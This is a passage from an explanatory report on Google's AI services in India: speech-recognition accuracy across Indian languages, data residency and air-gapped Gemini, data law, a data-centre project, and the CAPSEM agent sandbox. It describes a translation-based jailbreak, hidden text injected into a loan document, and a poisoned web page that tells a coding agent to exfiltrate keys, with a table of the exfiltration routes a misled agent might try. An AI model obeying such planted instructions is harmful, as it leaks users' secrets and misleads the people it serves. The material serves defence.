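| Tamil | 15.7 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| Malayalam | 21.7 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 26.0 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 17.2 | 23.9 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4 | 22.6 | 20.9 | 35.4 |
| Maithili | 25.6 | 30.8 | 24.8 | 24.7 |

The best system makes nearly four times as many errors in Bhojpuri as in Hindi, and nearly five times as many in Maithili. Bhogale and colleagues treat an error rate of 20 per cent as a rough limit for practical use, and no system stayed below it in every language. Training data explains only part of the difference between languages. Tamil and Malayalam attach many endings to a word, so one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error, whereas Hindi might divide the same word into three, with only one counted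 as wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro was the best system in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which is encouraging for one of the languages Google named in July. However, the researchers had used Gemini 3 Flash to list acceptable spellings, which may have slightly favoured Google's models.

The SraVaani paper reports much higher error rates for Gemini 3 Flash, at 36.1 per cent in Sanskrit, 45.0 in Bhojpuri and 50.0 in Maithili, compared with 14.5 in Hindi. The Bhojpuri rate is twice the one in the table. The phone test allowed for different spellings and told the model which language to expect, while the SraVaani test did neither. The SraVaani model had error rates of 34.8 per cent in Bhojpuri and 27.5 in Maithili, but it had an advantage because some of its training speech came from the same collection as the test.

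Speech recognition often fails completely in the smallest languages. Gemini 3 Flash had error rates of 72.0 per cent in Santali and 103.4 per cent in Manipuri. Manipuri has two scripts, and a recogniser that writes in the wrong one gets every word wrong, which may explain part of the high error rate there.

Specialised speech is hard to recognise even in widely spoken languages. On conversations about farming, Google's Speech-to-Text service had an error rate of 16.2 per cent in Hindi, 33.2 in Telugu and 70.7 in Odia, according to *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026). On medical speech, Gemini's error rate was 14 per cent in English, 19 in Hindi and 35 in Kannada, according to *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025).

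None of these tests measured Gemini Live, and they used Gemini models older than Gemini 4. The tests also measured transcription, whereas a native-audio model may answer sensibly without identifying every word. But a system that gets a third of the words wrong in Maithili is unlikely to hold a good conversation in it, and Google has published no evidence that Gemini Live does better.

Less evidence exists about how well the models handle the languages once the words are correct. Manish Gupta said Gemini 2.5, then Google's newest model, was the best available in about 29 Indian languages that the company had tested, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Being Trained to Understand Over 100 Indian Languages*. IndicGenBench, a 2024 test by Google researchers, also covered 29 Indian languages. The models of the time did worse in every one of them than in English at tasks such as translating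 and answering questions.

In a small, more recent comparison using the Hindi recordings, Pulikodan and colleagues gave a compact model accurate transcripts of what people had said about a photograph and asked it to find that photograph among 3,701. The model ranked the right photograph first 7.25 per cent of the time from the Hindi text and 9.25 per cent of the time from a machine translation into English. Gemini is far more capable than this model, but speech recognition errors cannot explain the gap because the transcripts were accurate.

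### Mixed languages, accents and safety

Many Indians switch between languages within a sentence, as the man in Varanasi did with "doctor" and "appointment". All ten systems in the Hindi test replaced English words with the wrong word more often than they did Hindi words, but the gap varied widely. Google's Chirp 3 did this for 10.2 per cent of Hindi words and 12.8 per cent of English ones, while Shrutam, an open model built for Hindi, did it for 12.8 and 28.3 per cent. Good training therefore seems able to solve most of the problem with mixed speech.

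Accents seem harder to handle. In the phone test, average error rates ranged from about 4 per cent in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44 per cent in one part of Kerala. Error rates were highest for people who had moved away from their home region. Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, more than a thousand kilometres south of Chhattisgarh, had rates of 55 to 65 per cent. Many migrant workers are in that position, and they have particular reason to want an assistant that speaks their language.

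Google has also worked on how Gemini sounds. At its main conference in May, it demonstrated an agent speaking Haryanvi, a dialect from the area around Delhi (Business Today, 2026). In November, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 regional voices worldwide. A familiar accent makes an assistant more pleasant to use, but it may also lead people to overestimate how well the model understands them.

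Conversation is also difficult to transcribe because very short utterances, such as "yes", give a recogniser little context. Amazon's system made errors in 10 per cent of words when people spoke for more than five seconds and 19 per cent when they spoke for less than two. Other people's voices also interfere. In the farming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate in Hindi fell from 53.5 per cent to 18.5 per cent when the researchers scored only the best-matching speaker.

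Safety filters may be weaker in the new languages too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly with examples in English and other major languages, and the models do not always refuse the same requests in other languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Models have improved since then, but Bhojpuri and Maithili also have little training data. A filter that checks transcripts will also miss a threat that the speech recogniser transcribed wrongly. Google's Indian example of such filtering is the moderation of local-language audio at the gaming platform STAN, which covers what users say to one another rather than what Gemini tells them. Google does not appear to have published safety results for Gemini Live in each language.

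### Bhashini, Sarvam AI and open Indian models

The Indian government launched Bhashini, its language technology programme, in 2022. It offers speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis as separate services, which public bodies and companies can join into a chain. The chatbot for the government's income support scheme for farmers uses it. Volunteers contribute recordings and translations through a companion site. Bhashini has the usual weaknesses of a chain, but a ministry that uses it can replace one part without changing the rest, and does not have to rely on a foreign company's choice of languages. None of the tests above measured Bhashini as a whole, but they did include IndicConformer, an open speech recogniser from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that has supplied models to the programme.

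Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, is the strongest commercial rival in speech recognition. By the researchers' count, Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate in 13 of the 15 languages in the phone test, though their own figures put IndicConformer a tenth of a point ahead in Maithili. A company that needs accurate transcripts of Tamil or Odia calls would have good reason to try Sarvam before Gemini, but it should test both on its own recordings. In the medical test, a Sarvam system added words that nobody had said, amounting to 39 per cent of the Hindi transcript's length, and such errors could be worse in a patient's notes than missing words.

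Sarvam's recognisers cover the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, which include Maithili and Sanskrit but not Bhojpuri. For smaller languages such as Garo, SraVaani is often the only system in these tests with a usable error rate. Its error rate in Garo was 9.5 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. But SraVaani only transcribes, so a developer would have to add a language model and a synthetic voice before anybody could hold a conversation with it.

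Google also works with some of these rivals. At the 2025 event it announced partnerships with Sarvam and two other Indian companies, Soket AI and Gnani, to develop AI models in India, according to NewKerala's *Google unveils major AI initiatives for India* (2025). The SraVaani researchers also acknowledge Google's support for their recogniser, which beats one of Google's own models in Bhojpuri and Maithili.

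## Running Gemini inside India

A company that builds on Gemini sends its customers' data to Google's computers, which may be in any country. Indian banks, insurers and ministries often need that data processed in India, because of a regulator's rule, a contract or caution about foreign governments. In July Google offered them two ways to do this. In the first, Google runs Gemini 3.5 Flash, the fast model behind ATL Saathi, in its Indian data centres and commits to keeping the computation in the country. The second uses Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud hardware and software, including Gemini, in a data centre the customer chooses, where it runs without an internet connection.

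### Storage, processing, operation and legal reach

Companies call very different cloud services "sovereign", partly because the word covers four separate matters. Two of them are storage, which is where files sit when nobody is using them, and processing, which is where a machine loads the data into memory and computes with it. A bank can keep its loan files on a disk in Mumbai and still send a copy of one page to a processor in Singapore each time it asks Gemini a question, though that copy may last only a few seconds.

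Operation means who installs software, reads the logs and can switch the system off. An engineer with the right permissions can do most of this from another continent. Legal reach means which governments can order somebody to hand over data. It depends on who controls the data as well as where it is stored, so both Indian and American courts may be able to order an American company to hand over data stored in Mumbai.

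Google makes separate commitments on storage and processing. According to Google Cloud, stored data stays in the location the customer picked. The place of processing depends on the endpoint, the web address that receives the customer's requests. Requests to the global endpoint may run in any country, and Google Cloud warns customers that they "can't control or know" which region handles them. Using the Mumbai endpoint avoids this only for models that Google has promised to process in India. *Vertex AI in the Tokyo Region* (Hamamoto, 2026) compared two of Google's tables and found that the models available in Tokyo did not match the ones Google had promised to process in Japan. Customers using the Mumbai endpoint have to check the same two tables.

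### Gemini 3.5 Flash with in-country processing

Developers get this offer through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the successor to Google's Vertex AI. It provides more than 200 models, according to eCommerceNews Asia, along with tools for connecting agents to a company's systems and supervising them. Google Cloud lists Mumbai as a location where it can run an agent's loop and store the agent's conversations and what it should remember between them. Office staff get the offer through the Gemini Enterprise app, where they can search their employer's documents and use agents their colleagues have made.

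Google had been running Gemini 2.5 Flash in India since July 2025. When it began, it gave speed and responsiveness as the reason and did not mention regulation. By December 2025, Mitesh Agarwal, Google Cloud's technology chief for Asia and the Pacific, was describing both arrangements that Google would announce in July 2026 as existing products. He told Mint, in *Sovereign cloud is destination next for big technology firms* (2025), that Gemini models had been in India "for a while" and that customers with extremely sensitive data could use Google Distributed Cloud. The clearest change in July 2026 was therefore the newer model.

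A newer model matters because Google commits to local processing one model at a time, and models retire. In a question on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the maker of a Canadian wellness app reported being notified that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter a phase-out stage in October 2026. The app's data had to stay in Canada, but the suggested replacements seemed to run only on global, American or European endpoints. Indian customers avoided that problem because Google had promised to process 3.5 Flash in India.

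In August, Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* listed 3.5 Flash as the only Gemini model for which the Gemini Enterprise app would both store and process data inside India. Two newer models, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, were available to Indian customers only through the global endpoint, and an administrator who switched one on had to confirm a warning that requests would go there. In early September, Hamamoto found that the even newer 3.8 Flash was missing from all seven Asia-Pacific regions on the Agent Platform, including Mumbai. Hamamoto's explanation, which seems plausible, is that Google has a limited supply of AI chips and runs new models from a few large sites first.

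In November 2025 a Google executive committed to "launching the most powerful Gemini models in India with full data residency support" (Das, *Google rolls out Gemini-3, with assurance it will localize India data*). Nine months later the app did not offer Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model than any in the Flash series, with full data residency in India. Customers also had to ask a Google account team for access to the Indian version of the app. Google recommends the global version to customers with no legal or security reason to avoid it, because it responds faster and gets new models and features first.

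Customers who need processing to stay in India also have fewer model suppliers to choose from. The Agent Platform's models include Anthropic's Claude, but Google's table of processing commitments for other companies' models has no column for India.

### Google Distributed Cloud

*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the two versions of this product that Google sells. The "air-gapped" version runs with no outside connection on hardware that Google supplies, while the "connected" version runs on the customer's own hardware and Google manages the software. Only the air-gapped version matches the July announcement, in which Google promised Indian customers that all supporting services would run "fully disconnected from the public internet", behind what it called a "physical airlock".

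Installing it takes much longer than opening a cloud account. Google first checks the site's space, power and cooling, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A hardware company then delivers complete racks. Since the racks cannot download anything, staff download the software on another computer, copy it to a portable drive and carry it in. They calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the one Google issued.

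The racks hold ordinary servers as well as AI chips, because the site has to replace everything a cloud customer normally uses over the internet. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* lists databases, access controls, intrusion detection and a cluster of three devices that protect encryption keys. Translation, text recognition and speech recognition need at least one server with Nvidia A100 chips or newer. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google used Nvidia's later Hopper and Blackwell chips for Gemini.

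For the connected version, Google Cloud specifies one model of Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, two terabytes of memory and six 2,800-watt power supplies. Machines of this class typically cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The encryption hides the bank's prompts from anyone who tampers with the server, and hides Google's model weights from the bank.

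The server connects to Google over the internet to verify that nobody has altered this protected software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. The air-gapped version has no such link, and Google says it cannot shut that version down remotely (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*). Despite their similar names, the two products therefore offer very different protection to a ministry worried about losing service in a diplomatic crisis.

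A disconnected site also receives security fixes late. Google Cloud (2026) released one air-gapped update on 26 January with an operating system image dated 10 December, and the next on 19 March with an image dated 7 January. A fix published on 8 January would have missed the March release ten weeks later, unless Google supplied it separately as an urgent fix. The customer then has to carry the update in and install it. The delay is less dangerous than on a machine connected to the internet, since most attackers cannot reach the site. Isolation does not stop every attack, though. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is widely thought to have entered the plant on a USB drive.

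It is unclear which Gemini model an Indian customer would get. The air-gapped version launched with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro in August 2025, with Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the first users. In April 2026, Sambi referred to the "latest Gemini Flash models". Google gave no version number in its July post. In June, Google Cloud's list of models for air-gapped customers, *Available Generative AI models*, included no Gemini model, only two models that help software search text. The list may have been out of date, but a bank would want the model version specified in its contract.

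### A bank's agent for loan documents

Suppose a bank in Pune builds an agent to check loan applications from small businesses. A shopkeeper uploads tax returns, bank statements and a property deed, 300 pages in all. The agent extracts the figures, looks up the bank's lending policy and compares the declared income of 90,000 rupees a month with the deposits, which average 78,000. It then drafts a note on the gap for a loan officer, who decides whether to approve the loan.

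| | Ordinary cloud, global endpoint | In-country processing | Disconnected installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including the shopkeeper's papers | May go to a Google data centre in any country | Go to Google's machines in India | Stay at the bank's chosen site |
| Outputs, such as the draft note | Come from wherever the model ran | Come from Google's machines in India | Stay at the site |
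| Logs | Bank chooses where to keep its own; some Google features keep others | Bank can keep its own in India; some Google features are exceptions | Stay at the site for as long as the bank decides |
| Gemini's weights | In Google's data centres in several countries | On Google's machines in India | At the site, though the bank cannot read them |
| Administrator access | Google's staff, within Google's controls | Google's staff, within Google's controls | The bank or the operator it appoints |

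The middle column describes only the model, but an agent also uses other components. To look up the lending policy, it probably relies on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Hamamoto found that Google had committed to regional processing for gemini-embedding-001, a common embedding model, only in the United States and the European Union. If the bank also uses that model to search the shopkeeper's papers, the Indian commitment doesn't cover their text, even though Gemini itself runs in Mumbai.

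The agent might also search the web to check that the shopkeeper's main supplier exists. In the Gemini Enterprise app, answers based on Google Search are available only through the global service, which temporarily logs some customer data. If the agent writes a short program to add up the deposits, Google does not promise to store that program's data in India. Google now runs Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers for attacks such as prompt injection, in India, but screening rules that Indian customers set up earlier still send text abroad. Google Cloud's *Locations for machine learning services* makes a further exception for any feature still in preview.

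The offer can still be useful, because the bank can switch to a different embedding model, turn off web search and recreate its screening rules. It can also block the global endpoint for the whole company, though Hamamoto notes that Google does not treat such a block as a commitment about where data goes. The bank's staff have to know about all these settings and check them again after each release.

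Administrator access changes least between the first two columns. The bank can hold its own encryption keys for stored files, but a model needs readable text, so the keys help much less during processing. The people maintaining a machine in India may also work elsewhere. A bank that wants only staff in India to have access needs a contract term requiring it, because a promise of in-country processing doesn't cover who has access.

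The disconnected installation closes these gaps but gives the bank more work. The bank's own administrators become the people who could copy the shopkeeper's tax return, so it needs strict access roles and a log that those administrators cannot edit. Sambi describes tracing and logging for every request to a model, which would help an auditor see why the agent flagged one applicant and passed another. The agent cannot search the web. Long files can also be a problem. At about 600 tokens a page, the shopkeeper's 300 pages come to 180,000 tokens, but the connected server's only supported model in June, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepts at most 128,000. A bank using that model would have to split the file.

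Running Gemini inside India does not prevent prompt injection. A fraudster could put pale text in a scanned deed telling the agent to report that the income matches. At a disconnected site, the agent cannot send the bank's files to the fraudster over the internet, but it can still write a misleading note.

### What Indian and American law require

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets companies send personal data abroad, except to countries that the government restricts, but stricter rules for particular industries still apply. Under its 2025 rules, the government can also order the largest or most sensitive data handlers to keep specified kinds of personal data in India, and it can set conditions on making Indians' data available to foreign states. A bank that buys in-country processing now is partly protecting itself against future orders of this kind.

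The bank remains responsible for what its suppliers do with the data, and fines for poor security can reach 2.5 billion rupees. The rules also require the bank to keep relevant logs for at least a year. Most of these duties were not yet in force, and Digital India, the government's technology programme, was still listing workshops in Hyderabad and Kolkata in November 2026 to prepare people for the Act.

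The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, is stricter. Since 2018 it has required companies that run payment systems, including banks, to store payment data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of an international transaction. It later clarified that a company can still process a payment abroad if it deletes the foreign copy and brings the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. In 2021 it enforced the rule by stopping American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers.

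Loan papers mostly fall under separate rules. The Reserve Bank's 2025 directions on digital lending require storage in India but similarly allow processing abroad if the data is deleted there within 24 hours. A bank could therefore lawfully use a foreign endpoint in some cases if it could prove the deletion, which is hard when it cannot know which country handled the request. Processing in India removes the need for that proof. The Reserve Bank also expects contracts for outsourced computing to let its inspectors examine the supplier's work, which is simpler in a room the bank controls than in a data centre Google shares among thousands of customers.

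Under the CLOUD Act, an American provider such as Google that receives a valid order must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored in another country. Congress passed the Act in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. American officials normally need a warrant or another legal order in a criminal case, and a company can object. But the Act's own procedure for objecting that an order conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain, and India has no such agreement.

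With in-country processing, Google could thus receive an order for the Pune bank's files, because it runs the machines. With the disconnected installation, Google should have nothing to hand over as long as the bank or an Indian company operates the site and holds the keys. An exception would be something like a log that the bank had sent to Google's engineers when asking for help. Such an order is very unlikely for one shopkeeper's tax return, but a defence ministry or a company under American investigation could reasonably plan for one.

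### Whether the trade-off disappears

Google says its disconnected offer "removes the trade-off" between frontier AI and compliance. This is nearly true of both offers for the loan agent, because reading tax returns and comparing two income figures does not require Google's strongest model, and the bank can meet the Reserve Bank's rules on location. A bank that wants an agent to search its own software for security flaws is worse off, because a few months' difference between models can matter a lot there. The disconnected customer gives up the most, since it gets models and repairs later and buys expensive hardware that may sit idle at night.

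To comply, the bank also has to tell the shopkeeper what it will do with the papers, collect no more than it needs and correct mistakes. Running the agent in Mumbai does not protect the shopkeeper if it reads a deposit of 78,000 rupees as 7,800 and the officer refuses the loan.

Critics of "sovereign" clouds from foreign suppliers mainly object to who controls them. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had not happened. The following month, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Storing Nayara's email in Mumbai would not have prevented the cutoff. Nayara went to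 the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Some public bodies have moved to Indian suppliers. Bhashini, the government's language service, now runs entirely on the cloud of Yotta Data Services, an Indian company, which says this keeps Bhashini's data and models "within India's jurisdiction". In Europe, Google relies on Thales and its subsidiary S3NS, among other partners, for sovereign cloud services, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026). In India, it has partnered with the telecoms company Airtel on what TelecomTV's *Bharti Airtel and Google prep sovereign cloud for India* describes as a sovereign cloud for government and business. A local partner helps with legal reach only if it controls the machines and the encryption keys, not if it mainly sells the service and supplies the network.

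Defenders of the foreign services have good answers to some of this. Yotta's AI chips come from Nvidia, so Indian ownership does not end dependence on the United States. Google can probably spend more on security than any Indian cloud company, and turning down its models means accepting lower quality. Local storage also makes it easier for the Indian government to obtain data. The Information Technology Act already lets officials order companies to intercept or decrypt information on grounds such as national security, and a journalist or activist may fear such an order more than an American warrant.

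Google's disconnected version addresses the critics' concerns better than its in-country processing does, because a site can keep working if relations with the supplier break down. The site would then get no new models or repairs, however, so it would slowly become outdated. An organisation that cannot accept that risk can run an open model such as Gemma 4 on its own hardware, as the National Health Authority is free to do with Aarogya Setu 2.0, but it would get a weaker model than Gemini.

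### Computing capacity and the Visakhapatnam project

Google runs its in-country service from existing data centres. It has had a cloud region in Mumbai since 2017 and one in the Delhi area since 2021. In late 2025 it added its own Trillium AI chips so that Indian customers could train and run Gemini models in the country, according to Construction World's *Google Expands AI Infrastructure Across India*. Google has not said how many chips it has in India, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay with newer models comes from a chip shortage there.

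A far larger site is under construction near Visakhapatnam, a port city in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. TelecomTV's *Google Cloud and Bharti Airtel prep $15bn AI hub in India* reported that Google would spend $15 billion on a 1-gigawatt facility between 2026 and 2030, with Airtel investing in the network. It is Google's largest investment in India. AdaniConneX, a data centre company partly owned by the Adani conglomerate, is developing the campuses with Google. The first part should open in 2028, so Google's July offerings don't depend on it.

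One gigawatt used around the clock is almost 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, or about half of one per cent of the electricity India generates. The site will probably average less than that, at least at first. Alexander Smith, Google's head of infrastructure and energy for the region, said in an AFP interview (The New Indian Express, *Power, water, jobs*, 2026) that Google pays the full cost of the upgrades to the power system and plans to invest in new clean energy in Visakhapatnam. He also said Google does not publish power figures for individual sites. Without them, residents will find it hard to judge whether the new clean supply matches the site's demand.

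Water has caused the strongest opposition. The city is already short of it, and campaign posters warn that people "cannot drink data", according to The New Indian Express' *'Struggling with water scarcity'* (2026). Smith acknowledged that Google's own assessment had found pressure on the local watershed, and said the company chose air cooling for this reason. The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026) reported that the AdaniConneX campuses will also use air cooling.

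If Google keeps to that design, the fear that the servers will use up the city's drinking water looks exaggerated. But air cooling usually needs more electricity, particularly in a climate as hot as Visakhapatnam's, and power stations may use water too. Google has also promised that by 2030 it will replenish 120 per cent of the fresh water it consumes. That target covers all its operations, so Google could meet it without putting any water back in Visakhapatnam.

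Opponents have raised issues beyond cooling in court. In August the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, asked the central government to respond to a challenge to the project's environmental clearance. *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* (Thyagarajan) reports that the challengers say the project threatens a drinking-water reservoir and officials did not properly assess its effect on a nearby wildlife sanctuary. That case concerns a data centre costing 177 billion rupees, a little under $2 billion, which is presumably only part of the $15 billion programme. *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* (Verma, 2026) reports a second case in September, in the state's High Court, which also questions the land allotment. The state government says it has taken steps to protect the environment.

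Construction went ahead in the meantime. In August AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026) described work in full swing and a hillside cut into bare red terraces (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). By October, according to The New Indian Express, activists were calling for a statewide pause on new data centres until the state knew more about their effects on the environment and nearby residents. No court appears to have stopped the work by early December, but the 2028 opening is not certain. Earlier in the autumn, a Finnish authority ordered Google to halt work at two data centre sites until it had completed the required environmental assessments.

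## CAPSEM, a virtual machine for each AI agent

CAPSEM is a free program from Google that runs an AI agent inside a virtual machine, or simulated computer. It limits the files the agent can open and the websites it can contact. These limits still apply if a planted instruction misleads the agent, which CAPSEM cannot prevent. In July Google offered it to startups and gave its full name as Capabilities Security for Agents. (The documentation spells the short name "Capsem".) It is mainly useful to programmers who work with coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI come already installed.

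### Why a coding agent needs isolation

A coding agent edits programs and runs commands to install software and test its work. On a programmer's laptop, it normally has the same permissions as the programmer, so it can open saved passwords and family photographs as well as the project. Even without an attacker, an agent told to clear a temporary folder may get the location slightly wrong and delete the folder above it.

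Programmers can make the agent ask before each command. But a long task may involve hundreds of commands, and people tend to stop reading requests they have approved many times. A fixed limit on what the agent can access works even when nobody is checking its commands.

Containers are the usual way to separate programs on one computer. A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other programs running. But all the containers share the computer's kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices, so a flaw in the kernel can undermine the separation.

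A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor gives it part of the real computer's memory and processor time, along with a few simulated devices. Hostile code that took over the virtual machine's kernel would still be confined to the virtual machine. Capsem's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the reason for using a hypervisor and describes containers as "not strong enough to be the outer sandbox boundary" (a sandbox is a closed environment for untrusted software). Virtual machines generally need more memory than containers and start more slowly, though Capsem's home page says it starts in under ten seconds.

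### How CAPSEM restricts the agent

According to Capsem's *Security Model*, the design trusts the laptop and treats everything inside the virtual machine, including its kernel, as hostile. By default, CAPSEM starts each session in a fresh Linux machine and discards it at the end. A programmer can keep a machine for later, but any changes an attacker made to it will also remain.

The agent cannot alter the basic system files, which are read-only. The kernel is also unusually small, at about 5 megabytes, and less code leaves fewer places for a flaw. Capsem's *Kernel Hardening* compares the kernel's roughly 200 enabled options with about 8,000 in a typical Linux system. The kernel cannot load extra components while running, and the machine has no remote login service. CAPSEM also checks the kernel and system image against known checksums before starting them, as Capsem's *Build Verification*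 describes, so a corrupted download should fail to start.

The agent works in a folder that the laptop shares with the virtual machine. When the agent requests a file, software on the laptop checks the file's actual location and blocks access if it is outside that folder.

The virtual machine has no real network card. Capsem's *Network Isolation* explains that the machine's web requests travel through an internal channel to a proxy, a program on the laptop that checks each request before passing it on. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so to read it the proxy presents its own certificate for each website, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Only CAPSEM's virtual machines accept these certificates.

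The proxy can allow a request, block it, hold it for confirmation or rewrite it, for example by removing a password. The rules can depend on the website, the page, the type of request or the text inside it, according to Capsem's *MITM Proxy*. A startup could let an agent read from a site but not post to it. The proxy blocks any site that the rules don't allow.

Companies can set rules that their staff cannot loosen. Capsem's *Settings System* explains that a programmer's choices replace the built-in defaults, and the company's choices replace both. An administrator could use this to switch off one AI supplier on every laptop. Security teams can also write detection rules, but Capsem's *Corporate Security* warns that these only record a finding. A company needs a blocking rule to prevent a leak.

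CAPSEM also keeps a log of each session where the agent cannot reach it. According to Capsem's *Session Telemetry*, the log records web requests, commands, file changes, and the model's text and tool calls. This would help an investigator a great deal, but the log keeps only the first 4 kilobytes of what each web request sent, roughly two pages of English text, along with its full size. CAPSEM also deletes the log when it deletes a temporary machine, so a programmer who notices something odd would need to save the log before closing the session.

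### A poisoned web page

Suppose a programmer at a startup in Kochi asks a coding agent to add a price chart to an app for fish markets. The virtual machine contains the project and a secret key that lets the agent save its work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The agent looks up a tutorial on a site the programmer has permitted. An attacker has edited the tutorial to tell AI agents to send any keys they can find to collector.example, a server the attacker controls.

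The page reaches the model because the site is permitted. If the model follows the planted instruction, finds the key and writes a command to send it, the request goes to the proxy on the laptop. No rule allows collector.example, so the proxy records the attempt and returns a "403 Forbidden" error without sending the key.

The network rules stopped this attack. The agent never tried to break out of the virtual machine, but the virtual machine still mattered because it left the agent no other route to the internet. The table shows what would happen to some other actions.

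| What the misled agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the key to an unlisted website | Blocked | No rule allows the site |
| Connect to a server by its numerical address | Fails | The virtual machine has no real network card |
| Use an unencrypted web connection | Fails | CAPSEM forwards only encrypted web traffic |
| Open the programmer's photographs | Fails | They are outside the shared folder |
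| Post the key on GitHub, where a rule forbids posting | Blocked | The rule covers that type of request |
| Post the key on GitHub, where posting is allowed | Succeeds | The request looks like ordinary work |
| Delete or change the project's files | Succeeds | The agent needs this access to do its job |

The last two rows are the main weakness. The startup wants the agent to save its work on GitHub, so it cannot forbid all posting there. It can allow posting only to its own projects, which would keep the key off a stranger's page, but the agent could still post the key in one of the startup's public projects. The startup can also block requests that contain the text of the key, but that rule catches only the text somebody thought to look for.

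The model's supplier is another permitted destination. A coding agent sends the supplier whatever the model has to read, which may include customer details if the programmer left real records in the project. CAPSEM can log this traffic, but blocking it would stop the agent from working.

A different risk is that the agent deletes files in the shared folder. By default, CAPSEM copies the folder every five minutes and keeps the latest 12 automatic copies, according to Capsem's *Hypervisor Architecture*, so the copies go back about an hour. If the agent deletes the app's test data at one o'clock and the programmer notices at three, the automatic copies will no longer include the data, though GitHub or another backup might.

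A small change to the program could do more harm than a deletion. If the planted text had told the agent to weaken the app's password check, the altered code would later run on the startup's servers and its customers' phones, outside any virtual machine. Isolation protects the laptop while the agent is working, but someone still has to review the code.

### Where the secret keys are

Google said in July that CAPSEM keeps "raw credentials entirely outside" the agent's reach, but the documentation describes weaker protection. Capsem's *Getting Started* says that the programmer's keys for AI services are stored in a settings file on the laptop and "securely forwarded into the VM at boot time". According to the spring 2026 description of the settings system, CAPSEM passes these keys to the virtual machine as environment variables, named values that programs there can read. It also creates a file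 of GitHub-style credentials and can copy in the keys that programmers use to log in to servers.

The agent in Kochi could therefore read its GitHub key, as the example assumed. According to the setup guide, keys for AI services are never stored in the virtual machine's file system. This makes a saved machine less likely to contain one, but it does not hide the key from a running agent.

A stronger design would keep the real key outside the virtual machine and give the agent a substitute. *CB4A* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, proposes a broker that issues agents temporary keys for narrow purposes. A stolen key would allow few actions and soon expire. The agent itself could still misuse its access, for example by posting something harmful on GitHub if it was allowed to post there.

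CAPSEM's proxy would be a natural place to add a broker because it already opens every web request. Google may have added one in a version newer than the documentation. A startup can check by running a session with a worthless test key and looking for the key inside the virtual machine.

### Whether the wider system "remains fully protected"

In the same announcement, Google made the stronger claim that "the wider system remains fully protected" if an agent is compromised or encounters a malicious prompt. Whether this is true depends on what the wider system includes.

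If it means the laptop, Google is mostly right. An attacker would have to get through several independent barriers, and an agent following a planted instruction would usually be stopped by the first. But "fully" is too strong. According to its security page, CAPSEM does not cover attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of shared hardware, and it offers no defence if the laptop is already compromised. Virtual machines can also have security flaws. CAPSEM's automated tests confirm that its blocks are in place, but Google does not appear to have published an outside security review.

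The statement is wrong if the wider system includes the startup's GitHub account, its customers' data and the program it is writing. The agent has legitimate access to all of these, and a virtual machine cannot distinguish a good use of that access from a bad one.

Google was more careful when explaining how it protects the agent in its Chrome browser. It called prompt injection an "open challenge" and described layers of defence meant to make attacks "difficult and costly". *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommended combining fixed controls with defences that use a model's reasoning. It also recommended that every agent have a clearly defined human controller, limited powers and actions that people can observe. CAPSEM is a good tool for limiting an agent's powers and observing its actions, but it does less to establish who is responsible for the agent's work.

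The gap is clearest for agents that spend money. A virtual machine would not stop a customer service agent from paying a false refund claim if paying refunds is its job. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration of such an agent that Google has published. Because an attacker may have manipulated the agent, safeguards outside the model verify its actions. Besides isolation, a startup with a refund agent needs checks of this kind, such as a rule that a refund cannot exceed what the customer paid.

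### Public since September 2025

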